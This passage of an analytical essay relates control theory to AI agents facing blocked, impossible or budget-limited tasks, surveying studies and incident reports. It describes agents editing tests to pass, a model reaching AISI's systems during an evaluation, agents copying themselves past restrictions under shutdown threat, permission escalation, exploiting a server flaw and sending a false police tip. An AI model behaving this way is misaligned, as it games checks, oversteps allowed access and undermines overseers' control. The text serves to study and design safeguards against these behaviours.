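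A tighter limit can reduce performance more. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning solved 86%. The groups differed in both time and reasoning, so the test does not show how much of the gap came from the deadline. These experiments are good evidence that stopping rules end wasteful loops. But none of the agents had a reason to get around the rule, whereas a patient agent might if its designer still judged it by the original reference.

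A stopping rule also has to cover anything the agent has started or scheduled. Freezing a control group halts the processes inside it, but not a job the agent has scheduled for midnight. The electric heater also stays on after the agent stops, unless somebody turns it off.

Kinniment's penalty on computation might make a separate rule unnecessary, since it can make switching off the agent's best choice. In her example, an agent has to solve puzzles of increasing difficulty and may stop after the easy ones. If the puzzles are hard enough, its best choice is to give up as soon as it realises this. An unreachable reference would then reduce the agent's effort, whereas it drives a controller with integral action to maximum effort. But this result depends on the penalty counting all the computation. If computation on somebody else's machine is not penalised, the agent can keep working on the puzzles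 there and shut down only its own computer.

The designer can also choose targets that the existing equipment meets easily, but which targets are easy depends on the weather. The hot-water heater can hold the room at 23 °C only while the outdoor air is at 11 °C or above, though it can keep the room between 20 and 24 °C when the outdoor air is as cold as 8 °C. On a colder day, the target has to move, for example by means of an artificial reference, or the agent again has a reason to look for more heat. An easy target also removes only the agent's reason to seek more equipment for that target. If more equipment would serve another of its goals, the agent still has a reason to seek it when the room is comfortable.

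The table compares these repairs against the three main ways around a cap on one actuator.

| Repair | More actuators | Higher gain | Independent helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cap for every process or agent | Open if each actuator has its own controller | Open | Open, and total effort grows with their number |
| One budget that helpers divide | Limits total effort, but a new direction of action can still extend reach | Open | Covers helpers inside the group or behind the gateway |
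| Charging a helper's maximum at the start | Limits effort that the agent commits in advance | Open | Covers helpers with an enforceable maximum |
| Cap on effect | Closed for the quantities measured | Closed for the quantities measured | Closed only if the measure includes what helpers do |
| Aspiration or range within easy reach | Less reason to add them | Less reason to seek it | Less reason to build them, but no limit on their methods |
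| Stopping rule | Ends the search, but installed equipment remains | Ends the search, but installed equipment remains | Works only if the rule stops the helpers too |

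## What AI agents do when a task is blocked, impossible or limited by a budget

A language-model agent learned its behaviour in training, and nobody gave it an explicit error to minimise. It may never reason like the patient agent that saved up for a radiator, or it may look for new means when that agent would not. Several research groups have given such agents tasks they could not finish, quantities to hold steady or budgets to keep to. Most were looking for cheating or waste, but some of their results also bear on escalation.

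### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by making existing programming tasks impossible. The tasks came from two collections, one of contest-style problems and one of bugs from real software projects. Each task has a written specification and a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right output. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected answer, for instance from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the right answer and added a second test that requires a different one. Each version has 103 contest problems and 349 bugs.

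Zhong and colleagues instructed the agent to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if it found one that was wrong. They counted each pass as cheating, because code that passed every test had to violate the specification. GPT-5, the strongest of their eight models, cheated on 76% of the one-off bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that passed them without meeting the specification.

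This would be like making the thermometer in the heated room read 31 °C while the room stays at 30 °C. It breaks a rule and hides the error, but it doesn't give the agent a second heater.

The effect of repeated failure is more relevant to escalation. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the conflicting bugs rose from 33% to 38%. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have raised the rate to 98%, so most agents apparently cheated early or not at all. However, agents with tools could run the tests themselves before submitting, so even a single submission may have followed many failures.

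Giving agents a way to stop made a much larger difference. In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues instructed the agent to stop if it found a faulty test, but it still had to complete a fixed number of turns and kept receiving failure messages. When they let agents end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bugs fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. This is fairly good evidence that some agents will accept failure if the system gives them a way to do so, though none of them was trying to protect a long-term plan from the stopping rule.

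Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, models that had mostly cheated by editing cheated less, but other methods of cheating still worked. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. It kept trying to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

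This model did extend what it could act on, by using a computer that the task had not given it. But this single case does not show that the task's impossibility caused the behaviour. Every model that AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's hacking exercises, most of which were solvable.

### Holding a quantity near its target

A thermostat's job is to hold a quantity steady, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave that job to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest task, the quantity H changes at each step according to

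H(t+1) = H(t) + a(t) + Δ(t),

where a is the amount the model chooses to add, never less than zero, and Δ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. The model earns a point for each unit it adds. When H is more than 10 away from its target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of distance. Each model played ten episodes of 100 steps in every task.

Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often managed well for tens of steps and then drove one far too high. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini added 325 units in one step to a quantity that was already 10,657 above its target. It earned 325 points for the addition and lost nearly 110,000 for the excess.

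The model's effort escalated here, but it wasn't responding to error as a controller would. The model could only add, so any rule for reducing the error would have required it to add nothing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, or may fall back on maximising because of how developers trained them. In either case, a habit would be overriding the reference. The experiment didn't include an unreachable target or let the model acquire new means of acting.

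Another of their tasks did cap what the model could add, at 10 units per step divided between two totals, and the program rejected any larger amount. The models rarely if ever tried to exceed the cap, but they often used all of it on one total despite a penalty for imbalance. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Haiku added nothing to the second total after step 10. By step 100 it was gaining less than one point per step from the first total and losing 460 for the imbalance. The cap held because the simulation offered no way around it, but it did not make the models use their allowance more sensibly.

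### Agents that can copy themselves

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents a target and a way to get helpers. The agent runs as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. A surge of requests makes its responses too slow, and it has to bring its load back to a healthy level. The instructions do not mention copying, but the agent can start more copies of itself, and three copies in total are enough. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models or model settings in ten trials each.

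Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 reached three copies in every trial and stopped. Fourteen of the 21 models exceeded three copies in at least one trial. Qwen-2.5-72b exceeded three in all ten of its trials, starting 66 new copies in total when 20 would have been enough.

This part of the experiment shows agents expanding their means legitimately, since starting copies broke no rule. Some of the excess may come from delay, which also makes a heating controller overshoot if its *k* is too large. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8b started a second copy, saw that the load was still high and checked whether the new copy was running yet. With reasoning off, it tended to start several more without checking. It exceeded three copies in five of ten trials with reasoning and seven of ten without, a difference that could easily be chance.

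In a second version, the instructions also forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources. An agent that obeyed had no obvious way to reach a healthy load, so this version resembles a control problem with an unreachable reference and available helpers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started no copies of itself. OpenAI's o4-mini started copies in two trials, down from nine in the first version, and Qwen3-32b without reasoning did so in nine, down from ten. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are unclear. According to the paper's text, all the Claude models complied, but according to its table, Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial.

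Zhang and colleagues then added a warning that the service would shut the agent down if it failed. With the warning, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They take this as a sign that a threat to a model's survival can make it disregard a restriction, but a difference of one trial in ten is far too small to show that.

The restriction was also only a sentence in the prompt. The cluster would still start as many copies as the agent asked for, so the experiment tested whether the agent obeyed a limit and could not show what an agent does when a limit stops it.

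In another task, the error kept returning because an automatic process repeatedly removed the agent's copies. Adding more to the same group worked only until the process removed those too. Claude Sonnet 4 made unnecessary copies in nine of ten trials, after making none in the first task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from none to seven, while Qwen-2.5-72b went from ten to none. The goal had also changed, from lowering a load to keeping a service alive, so the returning error may not have caused the increases or the decrease. If it did, its effect depends heavily on the model.

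### Keeping to a budget

A language model may exceed a budget that exists only in its prompt. Ye and Tan cite earlier work on a prompting method called TALE, in which models often exceeded tight token limits. A model that cannot judge how much it will need can go over a budget while trying to keep to it, so an overrun doesn't have to involve seeking more resources.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of judgement in five leading agents across four environments. At each step, the agent had to predict a range for the budget it still needed and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. Such an alert would signal that more effort will not close the gap, a signal that a saturated controller lacks. Stronger agents were not reliably better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between strength and budget awareness. *BAGEN* also found that training can improve the skill.

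Training agents to stay within a budget has not replaced enforcing the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) used rewards to teach agents to adapt to budgets of tokens, steps and calls to other programs, and still concluded that a strict budget needs a cutoff. Its experiments limited one resource at a time and used two sizes of one model family.

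One task in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives an agent a graphics processor and permission to call one named language model, which it can use as a helper. A single budget covers those calls and the calls that power the agent itself, and the run ends when that budget or the time limit runs out. The study examines whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap products that scale, which is close to Ashby's question about the person who builds a thermostat.

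Even tokens vary as a unit of effort. *Agent in a Bottle* gives different kinds of token different weights, and Khan notes that reusing a stored prompt can cost a tenth of the normal price, so a spending cap allows far more text when the agent can reuse what it has already sent.

### How much helpers add

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports token use for a product in which a lead agent plans a search and starts helpers to carry it out in parallel. A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A team used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

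Teams seem to do better largely because they use more effort. In Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. In another test, which involved finding obscure information, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Each agent also has a context window, which limits how much text it can work with at once (200,000 tokens for the lead agent). Each helper has its own window, and Anthropic describes teams as a way to handle tasks that exceed a single agent's limits. With helpers, the window still limits each agent but no longer limits the whole job, just as a separate cap on each of 111 agents does not limit their total. Anthropic designed the system to work this way, so no agent broke a rule.

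Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. Some agents searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist, much as the heater runs forever with a reference of 31 °C. The lead agent can also start more helpers when it judges the results incomplete, so it could keep adding them if the results stay incomplete. Anthropic does not say whether the searches for nonexistent sources led to more helpers, or how often such searches happened.

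Anthropic reduced the waste by putting guidelines in the lead agent's prompt. Finding a simple fact calls for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison may need two to four helpers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten helpers. These guidelines help the agent judge how much effort is appropriate, but a prompt cannot enforce them.

An agent can also give a subagent more authority than it should. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic's monitoring found "subagent permission escalation" in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. Even a small chance per response adds up over many responses, as it did for the quantilizer. The figure does not separate escalation prompted by a blocked task from escalation caused by carelessness.

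### Restrictions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its models had taken on outside websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model that could not finish a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the server to complete its calculations. In two other cases, models obtained public data that normally costs money.

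In a less dramatic example, closer to the problem of a capped actuator, several models used free outside services to get around a limit on input length. Anthropic sets this limit on some of its web-fetching tools, partly to block unwanted actions. The limit still applied to the original tools, just as a heating valve's maximum still applies after somebody plugs in an electric heater.

In other cases, nothing blocked the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The same model also submitted another form it should not have, because it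 expected one more confirmation page. In both cases the model misused tools it already had, so counting them as escalation would exaggerate how often blocked agents look for new means.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Its list of cases shows that models work around limits outside artificial tests, but not how often they do so. Estimating a rate would also require counting the times a model met a restriction and stopped, which cause no incident and are easy to miss.

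Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic classifier the company has built to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The model does not have to choose to stop, as it does when it is given the option to flag a programming task as impossible.

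### Habit or response to error

Different models can respond very differently to the same obstacle. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public tracker of agents' behaviour. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

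Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, where passing a check earns a reward even if the model hasn't done the task. AISI also thinks that the details of training matter a lot, and found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat at low rates, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. But an agent that has 100 independent opportunities to cheat each day, and takes 0.8% of them on average, has a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day.

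The programming experiments suggest the same thing. On the conflicting contest problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing only the instructions. The tests were equally impossible throughout, so failure alone could not explain the difference. Agents also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, which doesn't fit the simple idea that more difficulty produces more escalation.

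Habit and response to error can still overlap, because training may teach a model to try other methods whenever one fails. That habit would work much like the switches in Ashby's homeostat, and it fits Anthropic's description of persistence well. To detect it, researchers would have to keep the task and instructions the same and vary how long the agent goes on failing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) partly approximates this test by giving agents tasks singly or in chains, with chain length as a proxy for a longer job. But a longer job may go smoothly throughout, so chain length does not measure persistent error.

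### The combination nobody has tested

None of these experiments combines an enforced cap on effort, a target the agent can't reach within that cap, and tools or helpers the agent can acquire to get past the cap.

| Experiment or case | Limit on effort | Target out of reach? | New tools or helpers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, altered tests | Fixed number of turns | Yes, by honest means | Tools supplied, but no way to gain more turns |
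| Pihlakas and Kuriakose, two totals | Enforced, 10 units per step | No | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, first task | None stated | No, three copies are enough | Copies of the agent |
| Zhang and colleagues, with the restriction | An instruction only | Apparently, if the agent obeys | Copies of the agent |
| *Agent in a Bottle* | Enforced, shared with the helper model | Not the subject of the study | One permitted model |
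| Anthropic's web tools | Enforced on the tool | Yes, with that tool alone | Outside services |

The last row has all three elements, but it is based on incidents. Nobody ran the same tasks with a high enough limit, so there is no rate to compare.

Modest changes to the cluster experiment would fill the gap. Suppose the load requires three copies, but the cluster is limited to two. The agent could get more capacity in a way its instructions allow, such as renting a machine, or in a way they forbid. A comparison group would face a load that two copies can handle. If agents sought more capacity mainly when two copies were too few, and did so more often the longer the load stayed high, that would be evidence of escalation in response to error. Counting permitted and forbidden methods separately would distinguish this escalation from cheating.

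Another group could have the same two-copy limit and a single budget covering the copies, any rented machines and the agent itself. That would show whether a pooled cap still holds when the agent has a reason to get past it. The researchers should also let some agents report that the target is out of reach, since that option made a large difference to GPT-5 and o3.
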